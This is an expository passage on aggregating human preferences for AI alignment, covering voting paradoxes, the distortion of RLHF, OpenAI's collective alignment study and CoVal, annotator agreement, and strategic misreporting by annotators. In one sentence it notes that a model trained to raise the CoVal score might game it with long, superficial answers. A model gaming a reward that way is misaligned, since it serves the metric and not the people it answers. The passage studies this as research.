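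| Second choice | Y | Z | Z | X | Y |
| Third choice | Z | Y | X | Y | X |

X beats Y by 12 votes to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. Whichever option the group adopts, a majority prefers one of the others.

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners from this cycle. The Borda count selects Z, with 25 points to 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, which prefers X to Y, so Y wins. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons would rank the options as the Borda count does, with Z slightly above Y. A designer who looked only at the scores would see two good options and could not tell that the majority preferences form a cycle.

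Arrow's theorem explains why no cleverer rule removes the problem. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into a group ranking, and it sets four conditions. The rule must work for any rankings people might have. Its result must be a complete ranking without cycles. If everyone ranks one option above another, the group must do so too. And the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how each person ranks those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that the only rule that meets all four is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always become the group's.

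Majority voting fails the second condition because it allows cycles. The Borda count fails the fourth. If agent 3 ranked the outcomes D, B, C, A instead of B, D, A, C, every agent would still rank A and D in the same order as before, but D would overtake A by 6 points to 5.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a designer who wants to avoid dictators has to relax the fourth condition, which allows many usable rules. The theorem also covers only rankings, so a designer who can compare people's payoffs can still use the sum or the minimum. And the first condition requires a rule to work on every conceivable set of rankings, so a particular group may have no trouble. When people's rankings follow a common scale, such as when everybody has a favourite tax rate and dislikes others more the further they are from it, an odd number of voters never produces a majority cycle.

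### How much average utility a method can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues use two populations to show what information is lost when people answer consistently and their choices reveal only the order of their preferences. In the first, a change is worth +3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. In the second, it is worth +1 to half and −3 to the other half. Both populations split evenly when asked about the change, but it raises average utility by 1 in the first and lowers it by 1 in the second. No method that uses only the choices can correctly determine, for both populations, whether the change raises average utility.

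Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad such mistakes can get. Let $U(x)$ be the average utility of option $x$, with each person's utilities between 0 and 1. The distortion of a method is

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_x U(x)}{U(\text{what the method chooses})}$$

A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, people get a third of the average utility available. When choices are perfectly consistent, the Borda count has infinite distortion.

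Real choices are noisy, which helps because people choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores is $\beta$ times the difference in that person's utilities. A higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. At $\beta = 5$, someone picks an option worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 about 62 per cent of the time, and an option worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99 per cent of the time. The stronger preference therefore shifts the pooled win rate more, even if each person answers only once.

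If that mark grew in exact proportion to the preference, average win rates would reveal average utilities. But the curve flattens. In the example, the second gap in utility is ten times the first, but its excess over an even split is only about four times as large (49 points against 12). Strong preferences still count for too little, and the size of the problem depends on how much the curve bends:

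$$\kappa(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The curve's slope at zero is 1.08 times its average slope up to the largest possible gap when $\beta = 1$, about 2.5 times when $\beta = 5$ and about 5 times when $\beta = 10$.

No method can guarantee a distortion below $\kappa(\beta)$ from one comparison per person. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and there are many options. About a fifth of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With the right split between the groups, each option wins half of its comparisons with any other, so the data do not identify the special option. Its average utility is about 0.20, 2.5 times the 0.08 of every other option. With several comparisons from each person, an elaborate method might detect the minority, but the two methods that Gölz and colleagues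 mainly study would still not do so.

One of these is standard preference training, which fits one reward model and trains a policy on it. The other, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces scores with a game in which two players each propose an option, possibly at random, and each player's payoff is the margin by which people prefer its proposal. The method uses the equilibrium strategy, a lottery over options that no other lottery beats on average. For the four outcomes, the lottery always picks A, with or without the copies of D. For the 23 voters, it picks Y with probability 7/11, X with 3/11 and Z with 1/11, so the Borda winner, Z, is the least likely choice.

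| Method | Free choice among options | Policy must stay near a starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training | at most $\kappa(\beta)^2$; for large $\beta$, at least about $\beta$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | $\kappa(\beta)$ | $\kappa(\beta)$ |

The right-hand column matters because developers of language models usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. Suppose there are three options, popular, modest and niche, and again $\beta = 5$. For 97.5 per cent of people they are worth 1, 0.2 and 0. The remaining 2.5 per cent value the niche option at 1 and the others at 0. Almost every comparison involves the popular option. Both of the others nearly always lose to it, but the niche option loses slightly less often because the minority strongly prefers it, so the fit ranks it above the modest one. This does no harm if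 the policy can choose the popular option. But if the starting policy almost never produces that option, the trained policy has to choose between the other two, and it picks the niche one. Average utility is then 0.025, whereas the modest option would have given 0.195. Nash learning avoids the mistake by comparing the two options directly.

If pairs are drawn in a correlated way, as in the chain from D through B to C, the distortion of standard training has no upper limit for a given $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues therefore worry about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices. It shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

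These are worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose far less. Low distortion is also a modest achievement because it concerns only the average, so a method with a perfect score could still leave the same minority with nothing every time.

### Guarantees for every group at once

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) addresses that weakness. The designer names groups in advance, such as people over 60 or people with children, and the groups may overlap. The algorithm needs only one comparison per person to learn a single policy that can treat people differently according to their groups. With enough data, every named group gets the factor $\kappa(\beta)$, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional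 to the size of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite, and the policy is allowed to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Overlapping groups make this difficult. A retired parent, for example, belongs to two groups but can receive only one lottery. The algorithm keeps a candidate lottery for each group, gives each person a weighted mixture of their groups' candidates, and after each comparison updates all the groups that person belongs to.

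Brodkey and colleagues tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used some people's ratings to generate one training comparison per person and other people's ratings to judge the result. Each method had to stay fairly close to an even lottery over the coffees. For the worst-off of six groups, distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with the even lottery. Nash learning, which learns what the whole population wants, therefore left the worst-off group with less than a random coffee would have. In this test people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case the theory's guarantee doesn't cover, but the new method's advantage was similar with noisy choices.

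Coffee suits the method because each person can drink a different coffee. But everyone in a shared orchard gets the same regrowth, and everyone in an economy lives under the same tax schedule. If all groups must receive the same outcome, the algorithm cannot tailor it to each group, and the groups' best outcomes may be incompatible.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

A designer may first want to know how much disagreement the data contain. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that returns a spread of scores for each option instead of one number. They tested it on chatbot answers that annotators had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, after using a language model to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. Differences between the answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when all the data followed the helpfulness standard, and 77 per cent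 when they all followed the harmlessness standard. The share fell to 53 per cent when the two standards were mixed without labels.

They also used the spread to choose between answers. Another version of the model ranked answers by the bottom 1 per cent of their scores, so an answer did badly if either standard rated it very low. This version ranked the harmful answer higher in 13 per cent of prompts written to trick a chatbot, compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary reward model, and was nearly as accurate about helpfulness. Its ranking rule is close to the minimum rule from the hand-set approach, and here too it was chosen deliberately.

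Conitzer and colleagues suggest making such choices explicit when the rankings come in. A jury of several people ranks the same set of options, a voting rule chosen by the designer combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. This takes more of the annotators' time, because a jury of seven needs seven times as many rankings to cover the same options. Some rules don't need juries. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled win rates are enough for the Copeland rule, which scores each option by the number of others it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. The rule picks A from the four outcomes, with or without the copies of D. But in the example with 23 voters, every option has one victory and one defeat, so the rule produces a three-way tie. Changing the voting rule makes the choice deliberate instead of accidental, but the designer still has to defend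 it to people whose preferred option would have won under another rule.

A more informative approach is to fit a separate reward to each person or group and combine the rewards with an explicit welfare function. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that acts for several people, infers each person's reward from what they do, and maximises either the sum of the rewards or the smallest individual reward. Conitzer and colleagues outline a version for language models. A single model predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, and the designer applies a welfare function to the predictions for a representative sample of the public.

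Suppose the designer does this for the three agents and the rewards match their payoffs exactly. The sum then selects C, the minimum selects B and the product selects D, whereas the pooled fit selected A. After collecting the rankings, the designer has the same table of payoffs that a designer who writes the function by hand starts from, and must still choose how to combine them.

Fitted scores also have no fixed zero point. Adding 3 to all of agent 3's scores would not change how well they fit its choices, but each option's lowest score would become 5 for A, 5 for B, 4 for C and 6 for D, so the minimum rule would select D instead of B. The sum avoids this problem but, as in MAGPIE, gives more weight to agents who answer more consistently. To use either rule, a designer needs a common scale from a source other than the comparisons.

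*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) sorts people into clusters and trains a policy for each, instead of combining everyone's preferences. Each person compares pairs of behaviours, saying which one better serves a particular value, such as safety, and which one they prefer overall. The algorithm uses the answers about values to learn one reward per value, shared by the whole society, and the overall preferences to learn how much weight each cluster gives to each value. It alternates between assigning each person to the cluster that best predicts their choices and refitting the rewards and weights.

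In a simulated fire, 15 agents with five different sets of weights balanced professional procedure against saving lives at all costs. The algorithm usually found four clusters, sometimes five, and predicted nearly 97 per cent of the agents' overall preferences. In a driving simulation with 28 agents, 14 sets of weights and three values, it used four to six clusters and predicted about 91 per cent. Neither simulation involved people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that members of a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in the weights they give the values. That may hold within a profession, but it would be a strong assumption about a word like "equality".

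Keeping value systems apart works when each group can follow its own. Conitzer and colleagues compare it to a group that splits up for dinner because it cannot agree on a restaurant, and note that a national government adopting one system for all its citizens cannot do this. A planner with five policies for one orchard must pick one or give the clusters turns, and either choice requires a rule for weighing the clusters against one another.

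### When annotators have a stake in the result

All these methods assume that people answer honestly, but agent 3 has a reason to lie. Its true ranking is B, D, A, C, and if everyone is honest, A wins and agent 3 gets 2 apples. If it reports D, B, C, A instead, D wins and agent 3 gets 4. Agent 2, who prefers A, might anticipate this and report A, B, C, D. A and C would then tie for first place with 5 points each, and C is the worst outcome for both agents who lied.

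The Borda count is easy to manipulate, but switching to another rule does not remove the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every reasonable voting rule for three or more options sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. Some rules avoid this in narrower settings. Conitzer and colleagues consider three people who rate an answer 3, 6 and 6. If the system takes the average, the first person can report 0 instead of 3 and pull the result from 5 down to 4, closer to their own view. If it takes the median, the result stays at 6 however low their rating, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

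Fickinger and colleagues extend Gibbard's result to systems that learn from behaviour, where people first demonstrate what they want and the robot then acts for all of them. When the demonstrations matter little to people compared with what the robot does later, only two kinds of deterministic system give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, one where a single person decides and one where only two courses of action are possible. In a small grid world, Fickinger and colleagues fitted a single reward to two paths, one from each of two people, and let the robot maximise it. The second person did best by taking the path they really preferred when the two people wanted similar things, but when the two people's aims conflicted, the second did better by taking a different path to push the fitted reward towards their own goals.

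People have less reason to lie about their preferences when lying loses them reward. Suppose a person controls the system for 12 rounds and receives the reward for each action they choose, after which the system acts once for everybody. Their favourite action is worth 0.6 to them and the next best 0.5. If they misrepresent their preferences in half of the rounds, they give up at least $6 \times 0.1 = 0.6$, which is the most the system's single action could be worth to them. With more than 12 rounds, lying in half of them would lose the person more than they could gain. This deterrent weakens as the system's own decisions matter more, and they would matter far more for an AI planner that runs for years after a short period of training.

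Annotators lose nothing but time by ranking recorded episodes, whether they rank honestly or not. They often don't know how others will answer or how the system will combine the answers, which makes it harder to find a lie that would benefit them. Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on this ignorance. Hired annotators who will never live under the resulting rules also have little reason to lie, so the risk of dishonest rankings is greatest when the people ranking the outcomes will have to live with them.

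## Who ranks, what they are shown and how far they agree

Honest answers from annotators can still mislead a designer, because the result also depends on which annotators were chosen, which options they saw and which statistic summarizes their answers. OpenAI's collective alignment study of August 2025 illustrates these choices, since it went from recruiting a crowd to changing a rule.

### From a thousand people to a set of rankings

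The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its language models should behave. Its defaults affect everyone who uses the models, so the company asked about 1,000 people to rank examples of behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, they read four candidate answers, ranked them and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover different realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of its existing models.

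A participant could therefore choose only among positions OpenAI had thought of. If all four answers to a question about tax policy explain the arguments on both sides, the rankings cannot show that many people would have preferred a one-line reply.

Participants could write their explanations in their native language but had to be able to read English, so the sample from Japan included only residents who read English. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are, collected 25 judgements of every item, all from people whose first language is English. This restriction makes annotators less likely to misread an answer, but it excludes most of the world. For PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' answers in live conversations.

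The number of countries in a dataset is a poor guide to how well it represents them. In *CoVal*, a further analysis of OpenAI's study, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report that an average of 16.7 people rated each prompt. If those people were spread like the whole sample, five or six lived in the United States and about eleven in the other 18 countries, so at least seven countries had nobody ranking a typical prompt. Such data may show that participants in one country are generally stricter than those in another, but they can hardly show whether the two countries disagree about a particular answer. OpenAI had earlier run pilot studies of about the same size, and conceded in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

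### What the 80 per cent measures

To compare the participants' rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model and had the model use it to rank the same four answers. Participants agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

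Four answers make six pairs, so if the figure counts pairs, a typical participant put about five of the six in the same order as the model. The figure compares each person with one fixed ranking, so participants might agree with one another much more than this, or less.

Imagine two crowds. In the first, everyone has the same opinion about every pair, and they all reject the model's order on the same fifth of the pairs. In the second, four fifths of the people always side with the model and the rest always take the opposite view. Both crowds agree with the model 80 per cent of the time. But two people picked at random from the first crowd always agree with each other, while in the second they agree on only

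$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

of the pairs. (In a large crowd that is also the lowest possible value, if every pair counts equally and nobody declares a tie.) The first crowd has found a fault in the Spec that OpenAI could correct to everyone's satisfaction. The second contains a minority that loses every time, and any change in its favour would displease the majority.

The model that does the ranking is another source of doubt. OpenAI points out that the Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation, so a different model might apply it differently, and that its ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences. The ranker might therefore favour the kind of answer people tend to like, whatever the Spec says. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help to show how much the rankings depend on the Spec and how much on that earlier training.

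### How the rankings changed the rules, and who decided

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the crowd. In the other, a researcher read the rankings and explanations and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal thoughts. The automated method missed this, but it is easier to expand, because a researcher cannot read a million people's explanations. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they wanted the final proposals.

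The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, describes one that OpenAI adopted, which clarified that a model may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, politician or party, as long as the content does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. Many participants wanted to go further and allow political content tailored to its audience, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already favoured this but postponed it until it had done more work on safeguards.

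The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still barred erotica outside contexts such as art or science. It also included an example answer that criticises "conversion therapy" as unscientific, and an instruction to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent as a serious risk. Both fit themes in the survey, though this doesn't prove that the survey caused either.

There is a case for overruling the crowd on tailored political content, because participants saw only one request and four answers. Someone could rank the tailored message first every time, because it gives the user what they asked for, and still be horrified by a system that sends a different message to each of ten million voters, an effect no single prompt shows. In the commons game, a clip of one agent eating a lone apple also looks harmless, but the designer can show annotators the whole simulated episode. OpenAI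 couldn't do the same, since it had no recording of an election in which everybody used a tool that tailors political messages. OpenAI notes as a related weakness that participants ranked answers about erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional dependence.

But under this argument, the company decides which of the crowd's wishes have hidden drawbacks. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. The survey's participants had no vote. OpenAI also said that the more authority a rule has, the less likely public input was to change it, so the crowd had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

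### Asking for reasons as well as rankings

A ranking doesn't show why one answer won. The winner may have been shorter or more cautious, or may have sided with the annotator. In the same study, participants therefore also rated criteria for a good answer, and Hitzig and colleagues turned these ratings into CoVal, a public dataset. For each prompt, a participant saw six statements about what an answer might do and rated each from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). Participants could also write and rate criteria of their own. After language-model classifiers removed unclear, contradictory and irrelevant material, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

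To score an answer $x$, let $K(x)$ be the criteria it meets, $\bar r_k$ the average rating of criterion $k$, and $n_k$ the number of people who rated it. With $M$ for the highest achievable sum on that prompt, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k \in K(x)} \bar r_k \, n_k^{1/4}$$

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows slowly. If sixteen people give a criterion an average of 4, it contributes $4 \times 2 = 8$ before the division by $M$. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 9, it contributes $9 \times 1 = 9$, which is more than the sixteen people's criterion. Participants did not see one another's criteria, so nobody else could vote it down. This could be an advantage when its author has noticed something important to a minority, which pooled rankings can hide, but it also gives weight to one person's odd preoccupation.

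Averaging can hide disagreement about criteria that everybody sees. If eight people rate a criterion at +8 and eight rate it at −8, the average is zero and the criterion drops out of the score, as if all sixteen had been indifferent.

Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter version, CoVal-core, with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. A language model merged and selected the criteria, with human review. An answer's score is the share of these criteria that it meets. One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version, participants on average favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that does not scold the manager. CoVal-core leaves out both. Its four criteria for this prompt include warning the manager about the legal risks and pointing out the business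 advantages of having women in leadership.

All four items on the short list are sensible, but none covers whether the model should moralise, the question on which people's wishes conflicted. If a developer trained a model on the short list, whether it moralised would depend on its existing habits. Hitzig and colleagues say that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they publish the full version alongside it.

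Explicit criteria let critics test a disputed value judgment, which they cannot do with a bare ranking. On a prompt from a parent who wants to discuss the family's beliefs about being gay with their child, one version of GPT-5 scored higher than another partly because it encouraged the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot should not press that on a family can remove the criterion and check whether the order changes. But a developer who trained a model to raise the score might get long answers that cover every criterion superficially, a risk that Hitzig and colleagues mention.

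### How 60 and 75 per cent can both be right

Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with new sets of answers to 140 of the prompts. Predicting the original rankings would have been a weak test, since the same people had written criteria after reading the answers they ranked. The researchers recruited 982 people, 685 from the first study and 297 new participants. They ranked three answers per prompt: the original crowd's favourite, one that a language model had revised to meet more of the crowd's criteria, and one that it had revised only to be clearer and more helpful.

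When two answers had different scores, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, with both versions of CoVal and among both old and new participants. Hitzig and colleagues also combined the whole crowd's rankings into one per prompt by averaging the positions that participants gave each answer, which is equivalent to a Borda count. The scores matched this combined ranking on 75 per cent of pairs with the full version and 76 per cent with the short one.

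The two figures differ because no score can agree with both sides when people disagree. Suppose 72 per cent of the participants prefer the same answer in every pair, and the score matches their preference on three quarters of the pairs. The share of individual choices it predicts is then

$$0.75 \times 0.72 + 0.25 \times 0.28 = 0.61$$

Even a score that always matched the majority would predict only 72 per cent of individual choices, because the other 28 per cent go against the majority. A result of 60 per cent therefore does not necessarily mean the score is bad. Nor does 75 per cent mean that three quarters of people got the answer they wanted.

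It is less clear how well the 75 per cent figure holds for real conflicts of values. On the original four answers, the scores matched the crowd's ranking on only 61 per cent of pairs with the full version and 58 per cent with the short one. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two studies are hard to compare, because the original answers had a wider range of scores. But a wider range should have made prediction easier, since choices in the second study were more predictable when the scores were further apart. A more likely reason for the lower figures is that the original answers represented different viewpoints, whereas the second study offered three versions of the winning answer. If so, CoVal is better at predicting which version of a popular answer people will like than which viewpoint they will support.

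The second study also gives little evidence of what pruning loses. The full and short versions ordered about 90 per cent of pairs the same way and predicted the crowd's average ranking equally well. This is expected if the short version keeps the dominant views, because an average ranking mostly reflects those views. Detecting a loss would require comparing how well each version predicts the choices of the people whose criteria were removed.

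### What counts as respectful in an orchard

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) asked people to judge behaviour in a group, whereas most studies of this kind ask about a chatbot's answers. The setting was an orchard, a grid of 36 squares divided equally among four agents. The main agent picks apples and sometimes garbage, and it can enter the other agents' parts of the orchard. Twenty-one people from the researchers' institution, aged 18 to 39, labelled the same 50 clips according to whether the main agent behaved respectfully.

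Blair and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. Let $\bar P$ be the share of pairs of annotators who give a clip the same label, averaged over clips, and let $p_j$ be the share of all labels that are of type $j$. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e} \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

Suppose three people label four clips. They all call the first two respectful and the fourth disrespectful, but split two to one in favour of "respectful" on the third. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees on the third clip, so the average pairwise agreement is $\bar P = (1 + 1 + \tfrac13 + 1)/4 \approx 0.83$. Two thirds of the labels are "respectful", so people who labelled at random in that proportion would agree $\tfrac49 + \tfrac19 \approx 0.56$ of the time. Kappa is then 0.625, meaning the three people achieved five eighths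 of the possible improvement over chance.

The 21 participants reached a kappa of 0.336, about a third of the possible improvement over chance. Researchers conventionally call this "fair" agreement, though it is weaker than the word suggests. The same kappa can also correspond to quite different rates of raw agreement. Two participants would agree on 67 per cent of clips if both labels were used equally often, but on 79 per cent if one label were used 80 per cent of the time. Raw percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. In *TaP* (2025), which tests a method for producing preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 pairs of answers. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 if the choices were evenly split, but only about 0.38 if four fifths of them went one way.

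*TaP* also found that language models agreed with one another on more than 90 per cent of the pairs, more often than people did. The models could agree because they have learned the same habits, and on a contested question, annotators who hardly ever disagree may be missing some of the views people hold. High agreement alone is therefore not a good reason to replace human annotators with language models.

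How much people agree depends heavily on what they are judging. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025), three volunteers judged whether pairs of answers meant the same thing, and kappa was 0.9. In a second experiment by Blair and colleagues, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would harm someone, and kappa was 0.460. Agreement was lower still when people judged whether an agent in an orchard was being respectful.

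Their explanations show why respect was so difficult. Blair and colleagues identified 12 features that participants relied on. The most common was whether the agent stayed in its own quarter. Others included whether it picked up its neighbours' garbage, whether it took their apples, whether it went in while the owner was away, and whether it was only doing what a neighbour had done to it first. One person used a single feature, three used seven, and only one pair used exactly the same set.

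For each pair of participants, Blair and colleagues divided the number of features both used by the number that at least one of them used. The average was 0.357, about what two people would get if they each used two features and had one in common. Suppose the agent enters a neighbour's orchard, clears away the garbage and leaves. Someone who cares about boundaries will call this disrespectful, while someone who cares about helping will call it respectful. Both understood the same clip, so showing it to them again will not bring them closer to agreement.

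Several of the features also depend on the order of events, such as whether the agent picked up garbage before it ate an apple. A reward model that scores each moment separately would miss them.

### Is the disagreement noise?

Blair and colleagues tested whether the labels could train a reward model. They trained a small neural network for each person on 30 of that person's labels, and another on the 630 labels from all 21 people. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each of the two labels, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The personal networks averaged 59 per cent and the pooled network scored 48. In the self-driving experiment, where people agreed more, a personal network scored 79 per cent and a pooled one 77. When the networks worked from images, the pooled network did better, scoring 77 per cent against 67 for a personal one.

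Blair and colleagues conclude that the differences in the orchard are genuine and that more data would not average them away. The explanations are better evidence that the differences are genuine than the networks' results are. The participants all labelled the same clips, so the pooled network had 630 labels but only a small number of distinct examples. Because people agreed more than chance, the network could have beaten guessing by learning which clips most people found disrespectful. Its failure to do so must come partly from the difficulty of learning from so few clips.

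The researchers mainly proposed talking to people before fitting a reward model. Each participant first watched a few clips and explained whether the agent was respectful. A language model then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider. The researchers also used a language model to build reward models from the whole conversation. These predicted the person's later labels with a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for models that used only the first explanations.

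Reflection may change what people mean as well as help them say it. In interviews, many participants said that their idea of respect had shifted during the task, often because of a clip they had seen or a suggestion from the system. Participants labelled the 50 clips after the conversation, so the models that used only the first explanations were predicting people's new opinions from their old ones. This mismatch could account for some of the nine-point gain. Having some participants label the clips before the conversation could show how much.

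### The same person on another day

If opinions can shift within half an hour, a designer also needs to know whether an annotator would give the same answer next week. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer again in 68 per cent of them. When they had first called an answer much better, they chose it again 74 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. This fits the idea that people choose more consistently when they care more, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance.

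A person who picks their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, would also repeat a choice 68 per cent of the time, by the same calculation as for the second crowd above. Two people with identical leanings and the same inconsistency would agree with each other equally often. So some of the disagreement in any crowd comes from inconsistency rather than different values, and a designer can estimate how much only by asking the same people twice. The agreement figures for OpenAI's study and the orchard are not corrected for this inconsistency.

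Because the weaker preferences were so unstable, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the stronger ones. The researchers had already discarded 151 of 972 judgements because they were incomplete, failed an attention check or looked otherwise abnormal. Both steps are reasonable, but together they make people's preferences look firmer than they were, and a reward model that does well on such data may do worse on close calls.

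Repeated questions also help to show why people change their answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in PRISM in which the same annotator gave identical content different scores. In 57 per cent of them, the content was so generic that there was no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 32 per cent, people seem to have formed their opinion on the spot, on a question that they could reasonably look at in several ways. One annotator gave a chatbot's neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. (The study picked these cases because the scores differed, so they do not show how often this happens.)

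If people's answers are unstable because the content gives them nothing to prefer, the designer can average the answers or drop the item and lose very little. Averaging is less helpful when someone values neutrality while thinking about fairness but finds it evasive while thinking about honesty. The average then depends on how often each thought came up, which the wording of the question can influence.

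This probably affects judgements of group outcomes too. Outcome C from the earlier table gives the three agents 18, 4 and 1 apples, and outcome B gives them 5 each. An annotator might well choose C if the screen shows only the totals, 23 and 15, and B if it shows what each agent received. Whoever designs the screen then makes much the same choice as someone who sets the value function by hand to the sum or the minimum.

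## Letting the affected people vote on the rule or the objective

People who have lived under a rule know how it affected them, even if the designer could not see it. So a designer can let a group try two rules, ask which one its members would rather keep, and train a planner to propose rules that win these votes. The outcome function is then the number of votes a rule receives.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, built a planner of this kind at the AI company DeepMind and tested it on several thousand people. (Koster was also first author of the later common-pool study, in which the planner maximised a hand-set total.)

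### An investment game with three ways to share

Four players play ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the players.

Let $e_i$ be the coins that player $i$ receives, $c_i$ the coins the player contributes, and $\rho_i = c_i/e_i$ the share contributed. With $C$ for the sum of all contributions and $P$ for the sum of the four shares, three principles from political philosophy give these payouts:

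$$y_i^{\text{equal}} = \frac{1.6\,C}{4} \qquad y_i^{\text{libertarian}} = 1.6\,c_i \qquad y_i^{\text{liberal egalitarian}} = 1.6\,C\,\frac{\rho_i}{P}$$

The first ignores what people contributed. The second returns each person's own contribution plus its growth. The third holds people responsible for the share they give but not for how much they started with. Here is one round in which the richer player contributes half, two poorer players contribute everything and the last contributes nothing.

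| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins received | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coins contributed | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Final coins, equal | 10.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Final coins, libertarian | 13.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Final coins, liberal egalitarian | 9.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Equal sharing creates a social dilemma, because each coin a player contributes brings that player only 0.4 coins back. The libertarian rule removes the dilemma but preserves the starting inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule reduces the inequality but can give the richer player a reason to withhold. If all four players in the table contributed everything under this rule, each would end the round with 8.8 coins, but the richer player could have kept 10. When the poorer players contribute everything, the richer player gains by doing the same only if they each started with more than 5 coins.

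In a first experiment with 756 people, the richer player's contributions fell over time under equal sharing and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players who started with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat.

### Training on simulated votes

A planner needs far more games than people can play, so Koster and colleagues simulated both the players and their votes. As in the common-pool study, neural networks imitated the players, here from records of 4,809 ten-round games in pilot studies. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much they got back from the fund relative to the coins they received. The simulated votes therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model, with this score for each rule, where $y_{i,t}$ is the player's payout in round $t$:

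$$s = 1.4 \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{y_{i,t}}{e_i}$$

Suppose rule A pays a player 2 coins more than rule B over the whole game. A player who receives 4 coins a round has about a 67 per cent chance of voting for A, while a player who receives 10 coins a round has about a 57 per cent chance. The same 2-coin gain is therefore more likely to win a poorer player's vote.

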